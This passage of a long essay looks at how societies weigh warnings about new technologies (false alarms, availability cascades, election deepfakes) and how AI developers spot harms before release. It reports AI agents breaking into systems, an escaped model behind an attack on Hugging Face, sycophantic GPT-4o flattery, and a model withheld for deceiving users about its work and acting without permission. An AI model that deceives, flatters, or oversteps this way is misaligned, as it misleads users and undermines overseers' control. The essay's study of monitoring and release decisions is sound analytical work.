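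The suspicion is reasonable, and people who want strict regulation share it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. A leading company can gain from rules that slow its competitors, as Philip Morris may have done when it supported tobacco regulation in 2009, but that does not make the rules wrong. A higher threshold would address the objection about start-ups, and a regulator independent of Anthropic could set the pace of development.

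Politicians in Washington mostly left the matter to the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said on television in September that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. Saunders noted that the AI bill due for a vote that week concerned electricity costs. Members had introduced dozens of other bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and issued an accord that advocated measures similar to his evaluators, according to Amodei. But Congress had passed no law on pacing by early December. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expected the members elected in November to want stronger rules, which the president might veto.

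The attack therefore met some of Birkland's conditions but has not yet had the effect of the *Exxon Valdez* spill. It was sudden and public, and organised groups had proposals ready. But there were no pictures of the damage and no injured people to testify, and the president's advisers opposed the main remedy. Fewer than five months have passed, whereas the oil-spill law took 17, so it is too early to say the warning failed.

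The five dates for AI agents that break into real systems, with the United States as the country for the third and fifth, are:

1. Product in use: 2025, when several companies began selling agents to ordinary customers. Enthusiasts had experimented with cruder ones since 2023.
2. First credible warning: 2008, with Omohundro's paper. Wiener's warning of 1960 was more general.
3. Public issue: 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure.
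4. Official finding: 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions in its own test.
5. Binding rule: 2025, with SB 53, which covers one state. The recognition lag is 17 years, or 9 for anyone who starts with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

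## Alarms that proved false or too large

Historians study tobacco and leaded petrol because the warnings about them were right, so these cases cannot show how often warnings are right. If leaded petrol had turned out to be harmless, hardly anyone would know about the letter Mansfield Clark wrote to the Public Health Service in 1922 to warn about it. Finding out what share of credible warnings prove correct would require a list of all of them, including the forgotten ones.

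The 2001 volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a well-known collection of case histories, covers only real hazards that governments acted on late. Its 14 hazards include asbestos and the gases that damage the ozone layer. According to Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the editors also asked industry representatives for cases in which a precaution had proved unnecessary, but no suitable ones emerged.

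### Eighty-eight alleged overreactions

For the second volume, published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for such cases themselves. They counted a case as a false positive only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This produced 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction, most of them from just four works. For each case they consulted the latest reviews by international bodies, then national ones if there were none, and then individual studies. Their verdicts divide as follows:

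| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| There was an alarm but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

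The United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, after it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the way saccharin causes cancer in rats appears not to apply to humans. Another false alarm long delayed American approval of food irradiation, which kills bacteria with radiation. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn to make up for expected losses to a crop disease, but the disease did much less damage than expected.

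The remaining case, swine flu, was the most serious. In January 1976 twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. Their virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every new flu strain scientists knew of had been followed by a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. The epidemic never came, but some of the roughly 40 million people vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, which led officials to stop the programme.

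A critic could object that Hansen and Tickner made it hard for any case to qualify as a false alarm. It is difficult to show with high confidence that something is harmless, and they note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer. A harmless product can therefore stay among the unsettled cases indefinitely. They also left out alarms that led to no regulation, such as the fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism. That fear began with a study of 12 children. Large studies later found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell in the meantime. Most people would call that a false alarm. Some of the verdicts are also debatable, since the list of real risks includes the flavour enhancer MSG, which American regulators consider safe.

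The share of false positives depends heavily on how the cases are classified. False positives are about 5% of the 88 cases. Adding every unsettled case and every alarm without regulation would raise the share to 53%. That figure is too high, because some of those alarms may yet prove justified. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

Their result is stronger evidence that people can wrongly dismiss real dangers as scares. People looking for overreactions compiled the original lists, yet nearly a third of their examples were real dangers, including acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer.

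But the count does not support Hansen and Tickner's broader conclusion that fear of false positives is "misplaced". As they point out, regulators have concentrated on avoiding unnecessary rules. An agency that acts only when nearly certain will raise few false alarms and miss many harms. If agencies acted on weaker evidence, false alarms would increase, and a count from when they required stronger evidence cannot show by how much.

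### How an alarm can feed itself

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran offered an explanation of how a false alarm can win over a whole country. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described how this habit can combine with social pressure:

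1. An event or a campaigner draws attention to a possible danger.
2. People who know little about it take other people's concern as evidence, and become concerned too.
3. The more they talk about it, the more easily everyone can recall examples, so the danger seems more likely.
4. People who still have doubts keep quiet or pretend to agree, because they do not want to seem callous.
5. Their silence makes agreement look nearly complete, which persuades others and puts pressure on politicians.

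Learning from others, as in the second step, is an informational cascade, and hiding one's doubts is a reputational cascade. Kuran and Sunstein call campaigners who try to start the process "availability entrepreneurs".

One of their main examples is Love Canal in New York State, where buried chemical waste began to leak in the late 1970s. Quillette's *How Availability Cascades Are Shaping Our Politics* (2020) retells their account, in which officials measured the leaks and found them too small to make anyone ill, but the alarm grew anyway. A resident, Lois Gibbs, organised her neighbours, reporters came, and the government eventually paid for hundreds of families to move. In 1980 Congress passed a national law on cleaning up toxic waste.

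During an alarm, official assurances that a risk is tiny may have little effect. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in water. When the researchers described the cancer vividly, people offered about as much to remove a small risk as to remove one ten times as large.

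Hansen and Tickner, however, list Love Canal among the real risks. Later state studies found no clear overall rise in cancer among former residents, but found some signs of more premature births and birth defects. The officials' reassurance in the 1970s was therefore less well founded than it appears in accounts of Love Canal as a cascade. Parents could not wait decades for those studies, and they had reason to leave.

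Cascades spread true beliefs as well as false ones. Francesca Mani and her mother, who lobbied Congress about sexual deepfakes, fit the description of availability entrepreneurs, and the harm they described was real. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns can do good. A cascade therefore explains why concern grew quickly, but does not show whether it was justified. Cascades can also keep people calm. When most men smoked, a smoker could take his friends' lack of concern as evidence that cigarettes were safe.

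To limit the damage from false or exaggerated alarms, Kuran and Sunstein proposed a public database of scientific information about risks and better protection of civil servants from public pressure. The database is hard to object to, but protecting officials works only if they have good information. The Public Health Service did not when it relied on the lead industry's research.

### Radio, comics and the same research again

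Alarms about children and new media recur regularly and seem to follow a pattern. The number of radios in the United States grew from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children who listened to crime dramas on the radio and watched them at the cinema. She judged more than half to be severely addicted, and wrote that many took in the dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Many parents today would be very pleased if their child listened to radio plays.

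*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a repeating cycle with four stages. The public becomes worried about a new technology that takes up much of children's time. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry, and ask scientists for answers. Scientists begin work with hardly any theory to guide them. Before they reach agreement, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

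The third stage explains why research starts over with each new technology. Researchers usually begin by asking whether the technology as a whole harms children in general. After some years they find this question too crude and start to ask which content harms which children, and whether troubled children seek out the technology in the first place. Researchers on film and radio had reached some of these questions by the 1930s and 1940s. But they had built up knowledge about radio rather than about, say, how frightening stories affect anxious children, so those who later studied television or video games had little to build on. Orben suggests studying what a technology lets people do, since those findings could apply to the next device.

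Politicians often benefit from the cycle even when it doesn't help children. After the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency in 1954, legislators restricted comics, but young people's aggression remained a problem. Critics quoted by Orben argue that such campaigns also let politicians avoid dealing with poverty or bad schools.

Orben, whose own research found only a tiny link between technology and teenagers' well-being, does not conclude from this history that current worries about social media are mistaken. People stopped worrying about radio because television arrived, not because anyone had proved radio harmless. A list of past media panics is also selective, as a list of ignored poisons is, but in the opposite direction, since people retell the alarms that now seem funny. The cycle is a good reason to distrust early claims about what a technology does to a whole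 generation, but each claim still has to be judged on its own evidence.

### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

Experts expected 2024 to be the first "AI election", in which voters could not tell real recordings from fakes, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term global risk and said that AI was amplifying it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. In a poll six weeks before the US election, more than half of Americans said they were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information.

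An early incident seemed to confirm the forecasts, but nothing like it happened again on any notable scale. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

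In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use in elections worldwide that the magazine WIRED collected in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a copy of it to speak to voters. They estimated that making a similar fake without AI in each of the other 39 cases, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Another group's collection of false claims about the American election contained seven times as many "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing, as AI fakes.

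Kapoor and Narayanan explain this by distinguishing the supply of false material from the demand for it. AI makes such material cheaper to produce, but it was already cheap, and the hard part is getting people to see and believe it. The people most willing to believe a false story about a candidate usually oppose that candidate already. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before 2024 that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, so they had a stake in the result, but they published their classification of every case for others to check.

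Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, replied that such counts prove little. Their team at New York University had spent months building its own archive and found only 71 examples. Political consultants sent in very few, perhaps because voters dislike AI in campaigns. Meta and Google labelled some AI advertisements but left the label out of the data researchers could download, so the team's assistants had to open advertisements one by one to look for a small grey line of text. Brennen and colleagues agree that the worst predictions did not come true, but they reject the claim that AI had hardly any effect.

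Both sides can be right because they are discussing different effects. A fake that threw an election into chaos would have been easy to notice, so finding none is good evidence that it did not happen. But many small fakes in local races could shift some votes without any researcher noticing, so a low count is weak evidence against that.

Preparation might also explain the calm. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the American election, and regulators quickly and publicly punished those responsible for the New Hampshire call. If these measures worked, the record would look the same as if there had been no danger.

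### What the 2026 midterms added

The American midterm elections of November 2026 helped to separate these explanations, because campaigns were by then using AI on a large scale. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified 164 AI-made or AI-enhanced advertisements by early September. By October the total was 220, and Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) quotes the project as calling its estimate "almost certainly" too low. One advertisement showed a Democratic Senate candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*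 (2026) reports that final spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that Republican-affiliated groups placed 90% of the advertisements.

Safeguards do not seem to have limited the fakes. AI companies set up election "war rooms", which Newton (2026) called an old playbook in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*. OpenAI also stopped an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 invented news stories in real outlets. But when the Brennan Center, a research institute, tested popular chatbots that year, it found serious flaws. Most could not recognise AI-generated pictures, sound or video, even when they had made it themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

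Still, the predicted disruption did not happen. Open Measures' *After the Vote*, which tracked online political communities, found that the election results raised tensions but did not lead to disruptive activity. Javaid (2026) noted in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas and Republicans lost heavily across the country.

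The losses do not prove that the advertisements had no effect, since Republicans might have done even worse without them. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements. Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026) that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remained open. On present evidence, the 2024 alarm about disruption was much too large, but nobody yet knows how much AI changes votes.

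The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* warns that exaggerating AI's effect on elections can draw attention away from other harms, lead to poor policies and reduce trust in democracy. By 2019, worry about faked speeches had already drawn attention away from sexual deepfakes.

### Weighing the two errors

Anyone responding to an uncertain warning can err by ignoring a real harm or by acting against one that isn't there. Demanding stronger evidence reduces false alarms but increases missed harms. The best amount of evidence to require therefore depends on how serious each mistake would be.

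Let p be the probability that the harm is real, M the cost of missing a real harm, and F the cost of a false alarm, each compared with having made the right choice. Waiting has an expected cost of p × M, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Acting is better whenever

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that a mistake costs 10 units if people can reverse it and 90 if they cannot. The formula then gives the probability above which a regulator should act:

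| | The rule can be reversed | The rule cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The harm can be reversed | 50% | 90% |
| The harm is permanent | 10% | 50% |

With a threshold of 10%, most alarms may be false even if the regulator does everything right. Suppose a regulator receives ten warnings, each with a 10% chance of being correct. Acting on all of them leads to about nine false alarms, for a total loss of 90 units, and ignoring them all leads to about one missed harm, which is also a loss of 90. If the chance is even slightly higher than 10%, acting is better, although nearly nine in ten of the rules will look unnecessary in hindsight.

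Leaded petrol in 1925 belonged in the bottom left of the table, because sales could have resumed after a longer study but the damage to children was lasting.

Ford's decision to vaccinate Americans against swine flu looks better than its reputation when the risks are compared. At most about one vaccinated person in 100,000 developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, and about 6% of the reported cases were fatal. Vaccinating all 200 million Americans might have caused about 110 deaths, while the flu pandemic of 1957 killed about 70,000. If the vaccine worked perfectly, it would on average have prevented more deaths than it caused as long as the chance of a similar pandemic was above roughly 1 in 600. In early 1976 the chance seemed far higher than that. This calculation leaves out the cost of the programme, the more than 4,100 lawsuits and any loss of trust in later vaccines.

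One government adviser suggested a less drastic option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The stockpile could then go unused if no epidemic came, whereas injections can't be undone. The head of the federal disease agency thought distribution would then take too long. He had some evidence for this, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks. Keeping a decision reversible can lead to more deaths if the danger spreads quickly.

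In practice, nobody knows p exactly, and the two costs fall on different people. The European Environment Agency observed in 2001 that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and easy to assign, while the costs of doing nothing are scattered and come later. A company facing a ban on lead can tell a minister how much money it would lose next year, while children who have not yet been exposed have no injury to report. This tends to push the threshold too high for slow harms. During a vivid scare, officials are more afraid of being blamed for doing nothing, which can push it too low.

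Orben draws on the philosopher David Collingridge, who pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects, and hard to change by the time they are clear. He recommended choices that are easy to correct. For rules, this means deciding early on incomplete evidence, monitoring the results, and changing the rules if necessary. The monitoring is easy to neglect. For example, Congress required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 and did not repeal the requirement until 2000.

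## How AI developers look for harms before they happen

Setting rules early and revising them as evidence arrives requires someone to notice how a product affects people. With AI, the people best placed to notice usually work for the developer. They can test a model for months before release and study how people use it afterwards. Tobacco company chemists and Facebook's researchers had a similar head start. Developers' findings depend on which harms they decide to look for.

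### Where the warnings come from

The easiest method is to work through a list of known risks, such as the one DeepMind researchers published in 2021. This keeps a company from forgetting dangers that somebody has already described. But a list leaves out any danger its writers didn't think of, and it may put others under an unhelpful heading. DeepMind's list put a chatbot's encouragement of suicide under misinformation, so a developer following it might have checked only whether medical answers were accurate.

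Red teaming is a more open-ended method, in which a company asks people to probe a product, often by trying to misuse it, and to report whatever goes wrong. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers with backgrounds in 29 countries worked on the model between March and June 2024. During testing, the model occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's own voice, a fault that developers could easily have left off a list of harms to test for. Red teamers are less likely to find a harm that takes weeks to develop, because they know they are testing a product and most of them are presumably neither sleep-deprived nor isolated.

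Experts can forecast harms that no test can detect yet. Steve Omohundro predicted in 2008 that a capable system might break into other machines, long before anyone could have tested for it. But mistaken forecasts can be just as persuasive at the time, as were those about deepfakes and the 2024 elections. People inside AI companies also misjudge what their next model will do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it.

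Once a model is running, developers can search the records of what it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how large these searches can be. The company first had an AI agent search about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins, but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

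A search like this can find a single event among millions, but someone has to tell the software what to look for, which is harder for a growing delusion than for a web address. The search also happens after the event, so at best it catches a harm while it is still small.

User complaints can reveal harms that nobody at the company thought to look for. However, people complain only when they know something is wrong, and a man whose chatbot agrees that he is a prophet is more likely to give the response a positive rating.

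### What reaches an incident database

Developers can also learn from other companies' failures. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020, accepts reports of harm from anyone, and most of the reports link to news articles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news from around the world.

These databases usually record a harm only after a journalist has written about it, so their contents depend on what the news media choose to cover. Bryce and colleagues found that coverage of the opioid crisis fell when COVID-19 arrived. A database built from the same articles would have shown a decline in opioid harm that never happened.

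Uneven news coverage can make the rarer of two harms look more common. Suppose that software unfairly rejects 10,000 job applicants and that 1,000 people become victims of sexual deepfakes. If the news covers one in 1,000 of the rejections and one in ten of the deepfake cases, a database built from news reports will contain 10 rejections and 100 deepfake cases. Anyone who counts the entries will conclude that the deepfakes are more common, when the rejections are actually ten times as common.

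Trends are hard to interpret because once a harm gets a name, as chatbot delusions did in 2025, reports of it can rise even if the harm itself does not. A database of reports is therefore good evidence that a kind of harm exists, but not of how common it is or whether it is growing.

Reports required by law could correct some of this, since a company has to file them whether or not a journalist is interested. The Californian and New York laws cover only very serious incidents, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more. A company that signs it agrees to report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to physical or mental health within 15 days. But somebody still has to connect the harm with the model. The hospital staff who treated the Danish student heard him mention ChatGPT and did not ask about it.

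*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) says that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". Painter is president of METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. Such information would be most useful if it included near misses, which seldom make the news because nobody is hurt.

### Listed, measured and able to stop a release

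A company may know about a risk for years and still release a product that has it. It may have only listed the risk in writing, or it may also measure the risk by testing each new model for it. The risk can stop a release when the company has decided in advance to hold back any model with a bad enough result.

The GPT-4o system card of August 2024 contains examples of all three states. A few dangers were in the highest state, including persuasion, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. OpenAI had promised not to release a model that it rated "high" on any of these until safeguards brought the rating down to "medium". To test persuasion, it compared how much people's political opinions changed in response to GPT-4o's articles and conversations and to articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, which put it just inside the medium range.

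Within one testing programme, AI imitation of users' voices went from an odd observation to a measured risk. OpenAI built software to detect any voice not on its approved list and end the conversation when it found one. In the company's own tests, the software caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voices, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false.

Emotional reliance remained on OpenAI's list of possible harms. During early testing, the company noticed people talking to the model as if they had a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that such remarks appeared harmless but needed further study, and that a model that remembers details about its user could create dependence. It did not report a test for emotional reliance or set a level of reliance that would delay a release.

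OpenAI had good reason to begin with research, since nobody can set a sensible limit on something they cannot yet measure. But the release process did not require anyone to return to the question before the next version.

### The update that passed its tests

Eight months later OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their worst ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of how it got through. The company had four kinds of check:

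- automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and chat;
- hands-on sessions with experienced staff, known as "vibe checks";
- safety tests, mostly for harm that a malicious user might do, along with some high-stakes questions about suicide and health;
- a trial in which a small number of users received the new version and the company recorded their reactions.

The model did well on automated tests, and users in the trial liked it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. People at OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but new versions did not have to pass a test for either.

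OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because a few testers felt that something was wrong with it, and it chose to release the model. The testers had noticed a real problem, but they had no measurement to weigh against the good scores. They also had no agreed name for the problem that would have helped the company connect it to the relevant earlier discussions.

The user trial was also weaker evidence than it appeared. Among other changes in the update, OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes made the model more agreeable. OpenAI then judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well on that measure.

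Small trials also miss rare harms. If a trial of n people produces no cases of some injury, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A trial of 30,000 users with no crises would therefore be compatible with a rate of one in 10,000. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week, so that rate would mean 50,000 people in crisis. OpenAI did not say how many people took part in its trial, which recorded what they liked rather than whether they were well.

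In the two days after the release, OpenAI saw from how people used the model that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and later withdrew the update.

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and problems with a model's personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and user ratings looked good. For some releases, it planned an extra stage in which volunteers would try the model first. It wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

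OpenAI's 2024 system card was mainly about attachment to a model with a human voice, whereas the later update flattered people in text. It would therefore be too harsh to say that OpenAI ignored a failure it had predicted. A test for emotional reliance might have caught the fault, but only if it had included users who wanted encouragement for a bad idea.

### Would cigarettes have qualified?

Ten days before the update, OpenAI had changed its rules for the risks it watches most closely. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits close monitoring to risks that meet five criteria, and persuasion no longer qualified. The company said it would address persuasion through other policies. Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework divided experts, some of whom welcomed its clearer categories.

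Keeping persuasion on the list would probably not have stopped the update, despite how bad the timing looks. OpenAI's persuasion test measured whether GPT-4o could change someone's political opinion, whereas a sycophantic model tends to strengthen opinions the user already has. The framework also applies mainly to models that might have dangerous new abilities, and the April update changed GPT-4o's manner more than its abilities.

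The five criteria are a more interesting problem, because they determine which future harms will get the company's best attention. Two older products make a useful test, each judged by what people knew at the time:

| Criterion | Cigarettes in 1950 | Leaded petrol in 1925 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a causal route to severe harm | Yes | Yes, slow poisoning by exhaust |
| Measurable: a test can track the danger | Partly, by comparing patients' habits | No, doctors could recognise only obvious poisoning |
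| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes | Possible, but nobody could show it |
| Net new: existing means could not produce the same result | Yes for cigarettes in general, no for one more brand | Yes for lead in the air of whole cities |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can undo it | Yes, lung cancer was usually fatal | Yes for lasting damage to children, but nobody had shown it |

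Cigarettes would probably have qualified in 1950, after half a century as a mass product, but only if the assessors considered the product as a whole. A company that asked only whether its latest brand was more dangerous than those already on sale could have answered no every year. Leaded petrol would not have qualified in 1925, mainly because its harm would have been hard to measure. Herbert Needleman did not publish his study of lead in children's teeth until 1979.

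A slow harm can meet the criterion about sudden or permanent harm if it is permanent. The measurement requirement excludes more new harms, because early warnings usually come before anyone has a good test. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi similarly objects that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

OpenAI partly addresses this problem with a second group called Research Categories. A danger that does not meet all five criteria can go there while the company works on ways to measure it. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons risks there, along with a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. The group is a sensible place for harms that people suspect but cannot yet measure. However, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. The framework was never meant to cover every harm. OpenAI says it handles less severe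 ones by other means, and the sycophancy episode fell under those.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the existing version to rate the model Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, a level no OpenAI model had reached before. OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework because of Astra's hacking ability and the attack on Hugging Face, so there is little sign that a new version will do more to prevent slow harms to users.

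### The duty to look further

Companies that sign the EU code, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also use a structured process to identify any other systemic risk to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code lists public mental health as an example, and companies have to consider what they have learned from incidents and near misses.

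OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets this duty and the requirements of California's SB 53. It covers only the four risks the code names. OpenAI may have privately considered and rejected others, but the open-ended part of the duty has not yet led it to add a fifth category to its public list.

The company's definition of systemic risk includes risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage "arising from a single incident". Smoking killed thousands of people a year in England and Wales, but not in a single incident. The definition does not expressly exclude slow harms, but a team that works from this example is likely to think of explosions and epidemics first.

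Harmful manipulation is the category closest to what happened with chatbots. OpenAI describes it mainly as influence operations, election interference and other organised campaigns. It calls its approach exploratory, sets no levels of danger, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This approach is reasonable for propaganda campaigns, which a company can recognise from the behaviour of many accounts. But a company using this definition has no clear reason to look for a chatbot that confirms one person's delusion, because no campaign is involved.

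Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Google DeepMind is concerned about models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. One section argues that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a misaligned model could do harm. This is good practice, since critics can then challenge Anthropic's list as well as its results.

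All three companies have reserved the formal thresholds and senior review in these documents mostly for catastrophes. The documents don't cover all of a company's safety work, and a developer may test elsewhere for harm to users' mental health.

### The model OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop its release. OpenAI planned to launch it in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that it also showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked.

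*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports, from an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, that GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It would also continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Both problems were worse than in the previous model.

The decision resembles the one over GPT-4o. In both cases the model did well on the things customers pay for, but people inside OpenAI had doubts about how it behaved. In 2025 those doubts were based on impressions, and the company overruled them. In 2026 it had tests of deception and of staying within a task, and could compare the results with those of an earlier model. It had also promised after the GPT-4o update that a model's behaviour could block its release.

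Measurement was probably only one reason for the different outcome. Break-ins by several companies' agents had been in the news all summer, so releasing a model that was known to overstep its instructions would have been hard to defend. OpenAI's loss was also limited, because it was already working on stronger models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Giving up a launch for good would be a harder test of its resolve. The case shows that a developer can put a safety test ahead of a launch, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar harms, since by September everyone in the industry was looking for deception and unauthorised actions.

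Stopping a release also comes too late to prevent some harms, such as the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. Its new monitoring samples every token, or small piece of text, that a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. According to Constantin, the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed, and OpenAI requires it when training its more capable models by reinforcement learning.

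OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue a frontier training run. Ideally the document would be a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument used for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that AI is hard to analyse so rigorously. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate protections for research, use inside the company and public release.

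### Can companies judge their own products?

A developer that assesses its own model has a financial stake in the result, as Ethyl did when it paid for research on lead. The staff who do the assessment also depend on the developer for their jobs. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, which is a reason for outside checks.

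METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is one of the best tests so far of what such checks can add. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October with Anthropic that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. But they agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also left out of the public version examples that made its monitoring look weaker than readers would suppose.

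The two parties therefore reached the same verdict for different reasons. The difference matters because safeguards that work may also keep the next model safe, whereas protection that comes from a model's limited capabilities disappears as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they changed no conclusions at its request. METR had much more access to private data for a second review, which covered the section on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic could still remove confidential material, but METR could reveal that material was missing and whether it affected the findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already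 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Outside scrutiny can help even before outsiders have read anything. While gathering transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic discovered test records that its first search had missed.

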